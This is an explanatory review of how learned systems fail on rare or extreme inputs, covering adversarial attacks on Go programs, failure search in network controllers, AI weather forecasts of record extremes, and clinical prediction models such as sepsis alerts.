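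A match in July 2026 shows how different skill and robustness are. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2-1 with a two-stone head start. He won the deciding game by securing territory and avoiding complicated fights. Before the match, he said that beating AI in an even game was currently impossible, according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* (2026). The best human needed a two-stone head start to win by ordinary play, while the researcher using the cyclic attack had won after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start. The match didn't test the cyclic weakness, so it doesn't show whether the 2026 version of KataGo still has it.

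The win rates probably don't carry over to physical tasks. The adversary chose half the moves in each game and steered towards positions that almost never arise otherwise. Weather and electricity demand aren't chosen to exploit a controller's weak points, and a failure that takes a hundred deliberate moves to set up may never happen by chance. Wang and colleagues also accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. The comparison is closer where a real attacker can get a copy of the system and practise on it.

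Physical tasks also lack Go's clear definition of failure. As with the power grids, a useful search has to stay within conditions that can occur. It also has to separate the controller's mistakes from situations in which no action would have worked.

### Finding avoidable failures in network controllers

Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026), in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, do both in a system called REGUARD. They tested three controllers that had learned by trial and error. Pensieve chooses the quality of a streamed video, Sage decides how fast a computer sends data, and Park assigns jobs to servers.

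REGUARD looks for the conditions with the most regret, meaning the gap between what the controller achieves and what an alternative achieves under the same conditions. For a scenario $e$, such as a sequence of bandwidths and packet losses,

$$R(e) = J(\text{best alternative};\, e) - J(\text{controller};\, e)$$

where $J$ is the performance score. Suppose Sage delivers 1 megabit per second on a failing link where the best alternative delivers 2. The regret is only 1, although the performance is terrible. On a good link where Sage delivers 30 and an older method delivers 90, the regret is 60, so the search concentrates on cases like this one.

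The searcher is a trained program that observes the state of the network at each step and sets the next conditions, within limits that the operator considers realistic. REGUARD then runs the controller and several conventional methods separately under those conditions, and the searcher's reward is the controller's regret relative to the best conventional method. REGUARD changes the link rather than the controller's measurements, because altering the measurements directly could produce impossible combinations, such as heavy packet loss on an uncongested link.

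The researchers prove that the scenario $\tilde e$ that REGUARD returns satisfies

$$R(\tilde e) \ge \max_e R(e) - \varepsilon - \delta$$

where $\varepsilon$ measures how far the searcher falls short of the best possible search, and $\delta$ how far the alternatives fall short of the best possible controller. The theorem doesn't supply values for either, and a searcher that gets stuck, as some of the Go adversaries did, has a large $\varepsilon$. The regret found is a sound lower bound, but the formula is not a certified bound of the kind that α,β-CROWN proves for power grids.

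| Controller | Measure | Normal conditions | Worst found | After three rounds of repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve | Gap in viewing quality, logarithmic scale | 1.09 | 4.84 | 1.24 |
| Sage | Performance lost | 1.7% | 63.8% | 3.8% |
| Park | Gap in completion time | 0.3% | 43.5% or 33.5% | 2.4% |

The paper gives both starting figures for Park, and its reduction of 92.7 per cent matches the lower one. For Sage, the gap was 1.6 times the gap that random testing found, which implies that random testing had already found a loss of about 40 per cent. These failures were much easier to find by chance than KataGo's. Some of Pensieve's gap may also have been unavoidable, because the comparison is with an "oracle", which usually means a method that knows the upcoming bandwidth.

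In one scenario, a few large jobs came before a stream of small ones. Park failed because it sent 97.3 per cent of the small jobs to slow servers while fast ones stood idle. A conventional rule that picks the server likely to finish first sent 81.1 per cent of the small jobs to fast servers.

REGUARD repairs such faults without retraining. It compares the controller's decisions with those of the more successful alternative and derives short rules, such as one that reopens a fast server to Park when a slow one is backed up and the arriving job is small. If no rule applies, the controller's decision stands. The first set of rules removed 79 to 85 per cent of the performance gap on separate test scenarios and slightly improved performance in normal conditions. REGUARD then searched again for failures of the repaired controller, updated the rules and repeated the process. The last column of the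 table shows the results.

Searching again after each repair is the right test, given what happened in Go, but the experiments used the same kind of searcher to guide the repairs and to evaluate the result. The repaired controllers also did well on scenarios from other search methods. Training an adversary of a different design against the finished rules would be a harder test. The experiments used simulated and emulated networks, and the Sage tests did not cover fairness between users who share a link.

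### Does scale narrow the gap?

Larger models and more computing generally make failures rarer or harder to find, but studies so far have not shown that this eliminates them. In Go, raising KataGo's search from 4,096 to 10 million visits, about 2,400 times as many, cut the original adversary's win rate only from 97 to 72 per cent. The elongated attack's win rate against the nine-round defence fell much faster, from 81 per cent at 512 visits to 4 per cent at 4,096. But another adversary won 42 per cent of games against the same program at 65,536 visits, so a fall in one attack's win rate is weak evidence that the worst case has improved.

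*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 image classifiers trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. It measured how often a model that had classified a picture correctly got it wrong after the picture was altered with noise, geometric masks, added objects or changes of style. This failure rate fell by about 3.2 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training images and by 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in model size. The two effects overlap because the larger models also tended to have more training data.

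On their trend line for data, the failure rate drops from about 36 per cent with 1.2 million images to 23 per cent with 22 billion. Halving it again would take roughly 4,000 times as many images, if the trend continued. Selecting the data carefully seems to help more than adding images. The best model, DINOv2-G, had a failure rate of 10.3 per cent, and two models trained on about 155 times as much data came close but did not beat it.

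The alterations were fixed in advance, so these failure rates are averages over chosen distortions. A search against each model could find distortions that cause more failures. A smaller experiment in the same study resembles the Go defences. Models retrained on pictures with geometric masks could handle new mask shapes but not new colours.

*VanillaBench* (2026) compares classifiers trained to resist adversarial search, using AutoAttack, a standard set of automated attacks that make tiny changes to the pixels. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, the robust models were right on 82 to 94 per cent of unaltered images but only 27 to 64 per cent under attack. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, the ranges were 50 to 84 per cent and 26 to 64 per cent, while the best ordinary model scored 93.6 per cent on unaltered images. The robust models were therefore less accurate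 on unaltered images, and the gap remained substantial when the comparison used models with the same architecture. A stronger attack could only lower the scores under attack.

Zimmerli and colleagues also describe earlier work in which resistance to altered CIFAR-10 images improved with model and dataset size but levelled off near 90 per cent. Some of the remaining errors were on images that fooled people too, so they may not all be due to flaws in the network.

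In control, the evidence concerns extra training more than size. When Hè and colleagues retrained the three controllers on difficult scenarios, the performance gap in normal conditions widened by up to 24 per cent for Pensieve and 81 per cent for Park, and by a factor of up to 15 for Sage. Because all the weights are shared, teaching Sage to send more aggressively when packets are lost also changed its behaviour on links that it had handled well. These tests didn't vary the size of the controllers, so they don't show whether a larger one could learn the difficult cases without getting worse at the easy ones.

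## Weather forecasting: skill on record-breaking extremes

The atmosphere produces new hard cases every year without an adversary, and forecasts can be checked against the actual weather within days. Learned weather models now have lower average errors than physics-based ones for many variables. But they are trained on a few decades of past weather, and new records, when people most need a warning, lie outside that range. In April 2026, a research group reported that physics-based forecasts were still better on records. Two preprints from October 2026 reported the opposite for heat, using forecasts that give a range of outcomes instead of a single one.

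### How learned models forecast the weather

A physics-based model starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere and steps that state forward by solving equations of motion and energy. The leading example is the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Its high-resolution forecast, HRES, is a single run. Its ensemble has 50 runs with slightly different starting states, and the spread between them indicates how uncertain the forecast is.

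A learned model replaces the equations of a physics-based model with a neural network that receives the state of the global atmosphere and outputs the state six or twelve hours later. Each output becomes the input for the next step. The training examples come mostly from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. A trained network runs 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than a physics-based model, but most learned models still need a physics-based system to supply the starting state.

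Unlike the ACAS Xu table, weather forecasting does not have one correct output for each input. The atmosphere is chaotic, so two states that no instrument could tell apart can develop into different weather a week later. Even a perfect forecaster with today's observations could only give probabilities.

### Errors on the records of 2020

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared HRES with three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, which each give a single forecast. They divided the world's land, except Antarctica, into 244,450 grid cells and found each cell's highest temperature from 1979 to 2017 for each calendar month. Any temperature in the test year above the cell's maximum for that month counted as a heat record, so a mild day in January could set one. They defined cold and wind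 records in the same way.

In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, counted twice a day in every grid cell. A single heatwave can account for thousands of the heat records. Even so, only about one case in 1,100 was a heat record. If a model were equally accurate across all cases, doubling its error on every heat record would raise its overall root-mean-square error by only about 0.14 per cent.

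Over all cases, GraphCast and FuXi had lower temperature errors than HRES at most lead times (the time between issuing a forecast and the moment it describes), and all three learned models had lower wind errors. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had the lowest error at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest at short lead times and smaller beyond five days. The results for 2018 followed the same pattern.

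The learned models' forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. HRES's errors grew much less with the margin, and for cold records they hardly grew at all. The learned models also predicted too few records. Zhang and colleagues suggest that because these models essentially interpolate between past weather patterns, they have a soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data, which physical equations do not have.

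Two details of the test favoured the learned models, which makes HRES's better results on records more convincing. The GraphCast version used for 2020 had trained on data up to 2019, but the records are defined against data up to 2017, so some of them may not have been new to the network. The learned models also started from slightly better information, because their starting data, ERA5, uses observations from up to nine hours after the start of the forecast, compared with three hours for HRES.

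### Removing strong storms from the training data

HRES and the learned models differ in many ways, so comparing them can't establish that missing training examples cause the learned models' errors on record-breaking events. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* by retraining one network, FourCastNet, on different selections of the same data.

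For one training dataset, the researchers removed every moment when sea-level air pressure dropped below 988 hectopascals anywhere in the tropics. Stronger storms have lower pressure, so this removed roughly all Category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones, and about a quarter of the data overall. As a control, they removed a random quarter of the data but kept those storms. They trained the model five times on each dataset, starting from different random weights, then tested it on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, with 51 slightly different starting states for each storm.

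The networks trained on all the data, or on the control selection, forecast the strengthening of these storms fairly well, although they still made them too weak. The networks trained without strong storms did much worse. In their typical forecasts, the pressure barely fell below 980 hectopascals, while in the real storms it fell below 970. If the forecast began when a storm was already strong, they predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, all their forecasts showed a moderate storm, which would have falsely reassured anyone in its path.

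All three versions were about equally accurate for global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones. A forecasting centre that compared their average scores on the usual measures would therefore have had no reason to prefer the networks that could forecast a Category 5 storm.

In two further versions, the researchers removed strong storms in only one ocean, either the North Atlantic or the Western Pacific, from the training data. These networks still forecast strengthening for every test storm in that ocean, and for three of 13 Pacific storms they did about as well as the network trained on all the data. Strong storms outside the tropics did not make up for missing tropical ones, although their pressures were just as low, probably because different physical processes drive them. An event that is unprecedented in one region can therefore still resemble events elsewhere in the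 training data. Zhang and colleagues mention an encouraging example, the unprecedented rain in Dubai in 2024, which GraphCast predicted well.

This experiment is the best evidence that missing examples can cause failures on extremes, because the networks differed only in their training data and random starting weights. But it covers only one early model and one kind of weather, and removing every storm above Category 2 creates a much larger gap between the training data and the test cases than a typical heat record does.

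### Why a perfect mean forecast falls short on records

GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi were trained to minimise squared error or a similar measure. If tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36 or 40 degrees, a forecast of 38 has an expected squared error of 4, while a forecast of either 36 or 40 has an expected squared error of 8. Training therefore pushes the network towards forecasting the mean of the possible outcomes, even when the mean itself won't occur.

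A mean forecast looks bad if we judge it only on days that turned out to be extreme. Suppose that, given everything known today, tomorrow's temperature follows a normal distribution with a mean of 38 degrees and a standard deviation of 2. The local record is 40 degrees. The best mean forecast is 38, and over many such days its errors average zero. Now keep only the days on which the temperature $Y$ exceeded a threshold $u$. With mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the average shortfall is

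$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid Y > u] - \mu = \sigma\,\frac{\varphi(a)}{1-\Phi(a)}, \qquad a = \frac{u-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard normal curve and $\Phi$ the area to its left.

| Days kept | Share of all days | Average temperature | Shortfall of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| All days | 100% | 38.0 | 0 |
| Above the record | 16% | 41.1 | 3.1 |
| More than 2 degrees above it | 2.3% | 42.7 | 4.7 |
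| More than 4 degrees above it | 0.13% | 44.6 | 6.6 |

The shortfall grows almost linearly with the margin, much as in the 2020 results, even though this forecast has no cap. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) proves that any mean forecast has this property as long as the forecast information stays the same. Real error curves pool many places and days, so they needn't follow the rule exactly, but errors that grow with the margin are still only weak evidence of a cap.

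The example also explains why the learned models forecast too few records. Each day has a 16 per cent chance of a record, but a forecast of 38 never predicts one. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, argue that comparing such a forecast with HRES is unfair, because HRES simulates one way the weather could develop and does not average over the possibilities.

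But that argument does not fully explain why HRES had smaller errors on records. Suppose HRES worked like a random draw from the distribution in the example. It would predict the right number of records, but not on the right days. On days with a record, its average forecast would still be 38 degrees, and its root-mean-square error would be about 3.8 degrees, larger than the mean forecast's 3.2.

Wessel and colleagues' own results suggest that HRES differs from a random member of the IFS ensemble. On records in 2022, the HRES forecast was warmer than the ensemble average more than 80 per cent of the time, whereas a random member of a symmetric ensemble would be warmer about half the time. The finer resolution of HRES may help, or HRES may tend towards extremes in general. Judging forecasts only on records favours such a tendency because it ignores false alarms on other days, a problem statisticians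 call the forecaster's dilemma.

Zhang and colleagues knew of the dilemma and ran a check that avoids it. They selected the cases in which both HRES and a version of GraphCast forecast a record, whether or not one occurred, and HRES still had the lower error. That result is harder to dismiss than the original comparison, but it depends on which dataset is used as ground truth.

### Testing forecasts that give probabilities

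A fairer test compares ensembles with ensembles. Newer learned models produce dozens of different forecasts from the same starting point, each meant to show a realistic way the weather could develop. Their training rewards matching the whole distribution of outcomes, so it does not favor smoothing away the extremes.

The simplest score for such forecasts is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. Lower scores are better. If a model forecasts an 84 per cent chance of a record, it scores 0.03 if a record is set and 0.71 if not. The score is averaged over all days, so a model that exaggerates the chance of records gets a worse average. The continuous ranked probability score adds up these squared differences over every possible threshold. Counting only the thresholds above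 the old record gives a score for both the chance of a record and its size.

Wessel and colleagues used these scores to test two learned ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, on heat over land in 2022, with lead times from 12 hours to five days. They also tested the IFS ensemble, with and without a simple statistical correction fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019. The correction adjusts each cell's average and spread to remove persistent errors. The table shows the share of records that were hotter than every member of the ensemble, and two results for forecasts three days ahead. The last column compares how often records happened with how often the forecasts implied they would, so 1 is ideal.

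| Ensemble | Records above every member | Brier score for records, improvement on IFS | Records observed ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFS | 39–45% | – | 1.48 |
| IFS, corrected | 9–16% | 14% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 24% | about 0.97 |

The uncorrected IFS ensemble's forecasts were too cool and too narrowly spread. On 19 July 2022, during a European heatwave, the temperature in London was higher than any of the 50 members had forecast either 36 or 12 hours earlier. The learned ensembles assigned substantial probability to temperatures near the actual value.

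The corrected IFS missed as few records as the learned models, which suggests that much of the original gap came from errors that simple statistics can remove. Weather services routinely make such corrections, so the corrected IFS is the more relevant comparison. However, its miss rate was low partly because it forecast too many records, and the learned models still had better scores.

Even an ideal ensemble would miss some records entirely. The real outcome and the 50 members would be 51 draws from one distribution, so the outcome would be higher than every member about 2 per cent of the time. If the chance of a record was 10 per cent, nearly all of those cases would be records, and the ensemble would miss about a fifth of the records. A miss rate of 9 to 17 per cent therefore does not prove that WeatherNext 2 has a fault. The last column of the table is better evidence of whether its probabilities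 are right, and it suggests that they are.

### Deeper records, cold and wind

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned ensembles on heat, cold and wind in 2022, at lead times of two to ten days. The ensembles were WeatherNext 2, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast. The study defined records relative to 1979–2021 and measured how far each new record went beyond the old one, in units of the normal year-to-year variation at that place.

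For heat records, the four models scored 18 to 34 per cent better than the IFS ensemble two days ahead and 2 to 10 per cent better ten days ahead. For temperatures at least two units above the heat record, they scored 55 to 62 per cent better at two days and 26 to 46 per cent better at ten. For cold records, they scored 34 to 41 per cent better at two days and 9 to 17 per cent better at ten, and most kept some advantage on deeper records.

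Wind was more difficult. At a lead time of two days, three of the models improved on the IFS by 16 to 19 per cent, while GenCast-mini was 29 per cent worse. At ten days and two units beyond the record, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 were nearly 5 per cent worse than the IFS. Only ArchesWeatherGen outperformed the IFS at every lead time and every margin beyond the record.

The large gains on deep heat records don't mean that learned models forecast the most severe heat well. At two units, the data contain only 28 cases, counted by cell and time, and some probably belong to the same heatwave. In this test, the IFS ensemble also forecast such heat about eight times as often as it happened, so a model could beat it just by raising fewer false alarms. That would make warnings more credible, but it wouldn't improve forecasts for the days when records fall. For ordinary heat records two days ahead, about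 99 per cent of WeatherNext 2's improvement came from days without a record. On days with a record, its full forecast had a 3 per cent larger error than the IFS.

The two October papers reach almost opposite conclusions about the same physics-based ensemble. Wessel and colleagues found that it forecast too few heat records, while Van Velthoven and colleagues found that it forecast far too many deep ones. The papers probably disagree partly because they used different datasets as the truth.

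### Which dataset counts as the truth

No instrument measures the average temperature of a grid cell, so researchers compare forecasts with a reconstruction of the weather. They can use ERA5, which has a resolution of about 31 kilometres, or the starting state of each HRES forecast, which combines observations with a newer version of the physics-based model at about 9 kilometres. The two differ substantially in mountains, where the HRES data include local temperature differences that ERA5 smooths out.

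ERA5 and the HRES data often differ on which cases are records. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues found about 623,000 heat records in ERA5 and about 796,000 in the HRES starting states, but only 317,000 cases appeared in both. For wind in 2020, Zhang and colleagues counted 53,345 records in ERA5 and 338,235 in the HRES data.

Zhang and colleagues followed the usual practice of checking each model against its own kind of data, ERA5 for the learned models and the HRES starting states for HRES. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid and checked every model against both datasets. The table gives root-mean-square errors for two-day forecasts, all calculated on the same ERA5 records.

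| Records | Checked against | HRES | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather | FuXi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat (degrees) | ERA5 | 2.27 | 1.42 | 1.48 | 1.42 |
| | HRES data | 0.87 | 1.40 | 1.42 | 1.49 |
| Wind (metres per second) | ERA5 | 1.35 | 1.59 | 1.60 | 1.50 |
| | HRES data | 1.16 | 1.51 | 1.53 | 1.43 |

For heat, each type of model has the smaller error on its own data, so the ranking reverses when the dataset changes. This reversal also occurs over all days, so it isn't specific to extremes, and it persists when both models forecast a record. For wind, HRES has the smaller error on observed records with either dataset, so wind is the strongest part of the original finding.

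Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of GraphCast on heat records. Its developers had adapted this version to HRES data from 2016 to 2021, a period that includes the test year. HRES still did better on these records, although both models were evaluated against HRES data.

The ensemble results also depend on the reference dataset. Against ERA5, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2 had worse Brier scores than the IFS for heat records three days ahead, but better scores at three and a half days. To resolve this, Wessel and colleagues checked the forecasts against observations from 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2 improved on the IFS by 10 per cent at three days and 19 per cent at three and a half, and WeatherGen by 7 and 16 per cent. The stations aren't fully independent, because both reference datasets use station observations, but neither learned model trained directly on the station data.

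### What the ensembles leave open

At the stations, 50 to 52 per cent of heat records were above every member of the learned ensembles, compared with 62 to 63 per cent for the IFS. Some of these misses are unavoidable, because a single forecast for a grid cell can't reproduce the temperature at a sheltered station inside it. But people experience local temperatures, and a warning system that relied on the highest member of a learned ensemble would have underestimated about half of these records.

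Both October papers test only 2022, and a few large heatwaves can dominate a year's records. The models also trained on different periods. According to Van Velthoven and colleagues, the version of WeatherNext 2 behind the 2022 forecasts trained on data up to 2021, while GenCast-mini's data ended in 2018. Wessel and colleagues defined records relative to 2017, so WeatherNext 2's training data may include some temperatures higher than those "records". Van Velthoven and colleagues used a later baseline, which avoids this problem, and the learned models still did well on heat.

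The papers also leave out rain and tropical cyclones, where the storm experiment gives the most reason for concern. Wessel and colleagues accept that learned models may have trouble extrapolating. They claim only that this doesn't currently make the models' heat forecasts worse than those of the physics-based ensemble.

Zhang and colleagues expected probabilistic models to have similar difficulties, because they train on the same historical data, but did not test any in their article. In slides from May 2026, they described that evaluation as ongoing. That month, the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) quoted co-author Sebastian Engelke as calling physics-based models "indispensable" for the most extreme events. In Carbon Brief's *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*, co-author Erich Fischer called the results a "warning shot" against replacing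 traditional models too quickly. The October results weaken the case for relying on physics-based forecasts of heat, but physics-based systems are still needed because they supply the training data and usually the starting states for neural networks.

### Using a learned model to find rare events

Real weather records are too short to check the probability of a once-in-a-thousand-years heatwave. In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using PlaSim, a simplified physics-based climate model that runs fast enough to simulate 50,000 summers. They trained a network on 100 years of its output.

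The network, run alone 50,000 times, gave the wrong frequency even for heatwaves that occur about once a decade. A century of training data should contain around ten of those, so a lack of examples can't be the whole explanation. The network got both the average and the variability of the temperature wrong. It was deterministic, so the result may not apply to the newer ensembles.

The same network was useful for choosing which simulations to continue. The researchers ran 400 PlaSim simulations in parallel and regularly used the network to predict which were heading for a heatwave. They duplicated the promising ones, stopped some of the others and corrected the final probabilities for this selection. The method gave accurate frequencies for heatwaves as rare as once in 50,000 years, while 400 ordinary simulations were accurate only up to about once in 50 years. For the rarest events, it reduced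 the computation by a factor of up to about 100, although one measure for France showed a smaller gain.

Here the physics-based model simulates all the weather, so a poor prediction from the network wastes computing time but does not bias the probabilities. The simulated heatwaves could also fill gaps in the training data of future forecasting models, a remedy that Zhang and colleagues recommend too. The heatwaves' value for real forecasts would depend on how well the climate model reproduces real extremes, which the PlaSim experiment did not test.

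## Deployed systems in hospitals and on roads

In a hospital or on a road, a system's output affects what happens next, so evaluators can't check its predictions simply by waiting for the outcome, as forecasters can with the weather. If an alert prompts a doctor to give antibiotics and the patient never becomes seriously ill, the record looks the same as it would after a false alarm.

Records from deployed systems contain real inputs in their true proportions, including situations no test designer thought of, and they include real injuries. But no table or formula gives the right output for every input. The network is also only one part of the system, so a bad result doesn't prove that the network's output was wrong.

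A driverless car may fail to stop for a pedestrian because mud on a camera hid the pedestrian, or because the network received a clear image and labelled the pedestrian as a signpost. The network may also have labelled the pedestrian correctly, with the failure caused by the conventional software that plans the car's path or by a remote worker's instruction to proceed. Only the mislabelling is an error in the learned relation between inputs and outputs. To identify the cause, investigators need to know what the network received and returned at the time of the failure, and public records rarely include either.

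### Test patients for mortality models

Hospital data contain few patients with extreme readings, so an ordinary test set can hardly measure how a model responds to them. In 2025, Pias, Afrose and colleagues created artificial patients with such readings for *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*. They trained models to predict whether an intensive-care patient would die in hospital, using 48 hours of measurements from each of 21,139 stays, 13.2 per cent of which ended in death.

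The researchers took five real patients who had survived with healthy readings and moved one or more vital signs into a dangerous range for the whole 48 hours, leaving everything else unchanged. This produced about 177,000 test cases. They made 12 more by following the gradient of a network's loss, as an adversarial search does, so that a healthy patient gradually got worse. A predicted risk of death above a threshold, 0.22 in the main tests, counted as an alert.

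The table compares logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, with two LSTMs, networks that process a series of measurements step by step. The channel-wise LSTM processes each vital sign separately before combining them.

| Test cases recognised | Logistic regression | LSTM | Channel-wise LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vital sign abnormal | 37.7% | 37.8% | 22.4% |
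| Several vital signs abnormal | 6.2% | 45.7% | 69.3% |
| Gradual deterioration | 4 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 4 of 12 |

Pias and colleagues say in summary that the models failed to recognise 66 per cent of the injuries. On a simple average, the three models missed 67 per cent of cases with one abnormal sign and 60 per cent of cases with several. The LSTM's better score on gradual deterioration may be due to the search method, which used the LSTM's own gradient and started from survivors. Raising the loss therefore probably meant raising the LSTM's estimate of the risk. Its average risk estimate for the cases it caught was 0.22 or 0.23, barely enough for an alert.

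Some predictions were also inconsistent. The Glasgow Coma Scale scores a patient's eye, speech and movement responses, and lower totals mean a more severe injury. For a patient with normal eye and speech responses and a movement score of 3 out of 6, the channel-wise network predicted a 58 per cent risk of death. When the movement score dropped to 1, the predicted risk fell to 1 per cent. Patients who can talk normally but don't move at all are unusual, so the network's training data probably included few of them.

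Many vital signs are dangerous when they are either too high or too low, so the risk should follow a U-shaped curve. Logistic regression can only make risk rise or fall steadily. Both LSTMs are flexible enough to produce a U shape, but only the standard one did, and only for systolic blood pressure (the upper of the two readings). In the training data, most readings were near the middle of the range, and the readings of patients who died were fairly similar to those of patients who survived.

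Giving deaths more weight in training, or adding artificial records of deaths, made little difference. These methods reuse or blend existing records, so they add few examples of extreme readings. A transformer responded better than the LSTM but still missed very slow breathing and very high temperatures.

The 66 per cent figure depends on labels that are open to question. Doctors reviewed only 18 of the test cases, and the researchers labelled the rest as deaths because the readings were outside published healthy ranges. A patient with high blood sugar and otherwise normal readings may well survive, especially with treatment, so a low predicted risk isn't always wrong. Changing one reading at a time can also produce combinations that no patient could have, such as a diastolic blood pressure higher than the systolic.

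The study's tests on breast cancer have a similar problem. The researchers labelled cases with even a small tumour as unlikely to survive five years, although 87 per cent of the patients in the data did survive. The network gave no alert for any tumour size on its own, but it recognised at least 90 per cent of cases in which tumour size, lymph nodes and grade were all severe. Part of the apparent failure on single measurements may therefore come from overly pessimistic labels.

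The findings on inconsistent predictions and flat responses don't depend on exact labels, so they are stronger evidence of a fault in the relation the models learned. The researchers trained these models themselves on public data, so the results don't measure how any hospital's system performs. Pias and colleagues also warn that training for a low Lipschitz constant could make a model even less responsive to a patient who is getting worse. The image-reconstruction networks that became stable by erasing small details had a similar weakness.

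### Sepsis alerts in use

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites evidence that each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4 per cent increase in mortality, so an early warning could save lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, released a model to predict sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

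Independent tests of the first version of the sepsis model were often disappointing. They used the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports published values from 0.47 to 0.83. One possible reason for the weak results is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so a patient's score could rise too late for the warning to be useful.

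In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can tune to its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The first version is a form of logistic regression and the second is a collection of decision trees. Neither is a neural network, but the study still shows what happens when hospitals deploy a learned model.

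To compare the sites, the researchers set the alert threshold at each site so that the model flagged 60 per cent of patients who developed sepsis. The model missed the other 40 per cent because of that choice, and a lower threshold would catch more patients but raise more false alarms.

| Second version | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
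| Score needed for an alert, out of 100 | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

At Michigan, 1,345 patients in the test developed sepsis. The model flagged about 807 of them and missed about 538. It also flagged about 5,300 patients who didn't develop sepsis. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have had fewer false alarms but missed more cases. A hospital therefore can't rely on another site's results, even with the same product.

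The last row shows patients who developed sepsis within an hour of evaluation, before a blood count was available. Epic advises against using the model's scores at that stage because they vary too much. Counting these patients as missed would reduce the share flagged at Michigan from 60 to about 42 per cent. No system could have given much warning for these patients, but a hospital that expects the alert to cover every case needs the lower figure.

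The model's measured performance also depends on what is counted. When whole visits are scored, a single high score at any time before sepsis begins counts as a success. The researchers also assessed the individual scores, which were calculated every 15 minutes. Of the scores calculated less than four hours before sepsis, 25 to 44 per cent were above the threshold. Only 2 to 4 per cent of all high scores were followed by sepsis within four hours.

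The second version was clearly better than the first, whose AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 at the same sites. Its performance fell only slightly when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors first ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test. For the cases it caught, its median lead over the doctors ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours.

None of this shows that the alerts helped patients. The definition of sepsis includes ordering a culture and giving antibiotics, so an alert that changed what doctors did could also change who counted as a case. The rate of sepsis stayed close to its historical level after the hospitals introduced the model, which suggests that this effect was small and that the alerts didn't prevent many cases. Earlier treatment could still have made some cases less severe.

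### Dangerous subtypes behind a single label

A good overall score can also hide failures on a type of patient that has no label of its own in the data. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) calls this hidden stratification. For example, the label "lung cancer" covers both solid and partly solid tumours, which look different on a scan. The paper found performance differences of up to 20 per cent on clinically important subsets.

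A neural network used to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays can miss the most dangerous cases, which are the untreated ones. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, which is easy to see on an X-ray, so a network can learn to detect the drain instead. Suppose 80 per cent of the collapsed lungs in a test set already have a drain, and the network detects 95 per cent of those but only half of the untreated ones. Its overall detection rate would still be 86 per cent.

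A useful measure here is the average error in the worst group $g$:

$$E_{\text{group}} = \max_{g}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,|f(x)-\hat f(x)| \;\middle|\; x \in g\,\right]$$

If the groups together include every patient, this value lies between the average error and the worst-case error. Unlike the worst-case error, it can be estimated from test data, because each group has many members. However, the groups have to be defined first. The 2019 paper describes three ways to find them: experts can add more detailed labels, people can examine the model's mistakes for patterns, or an algorithm can search for clusters of similar cases.

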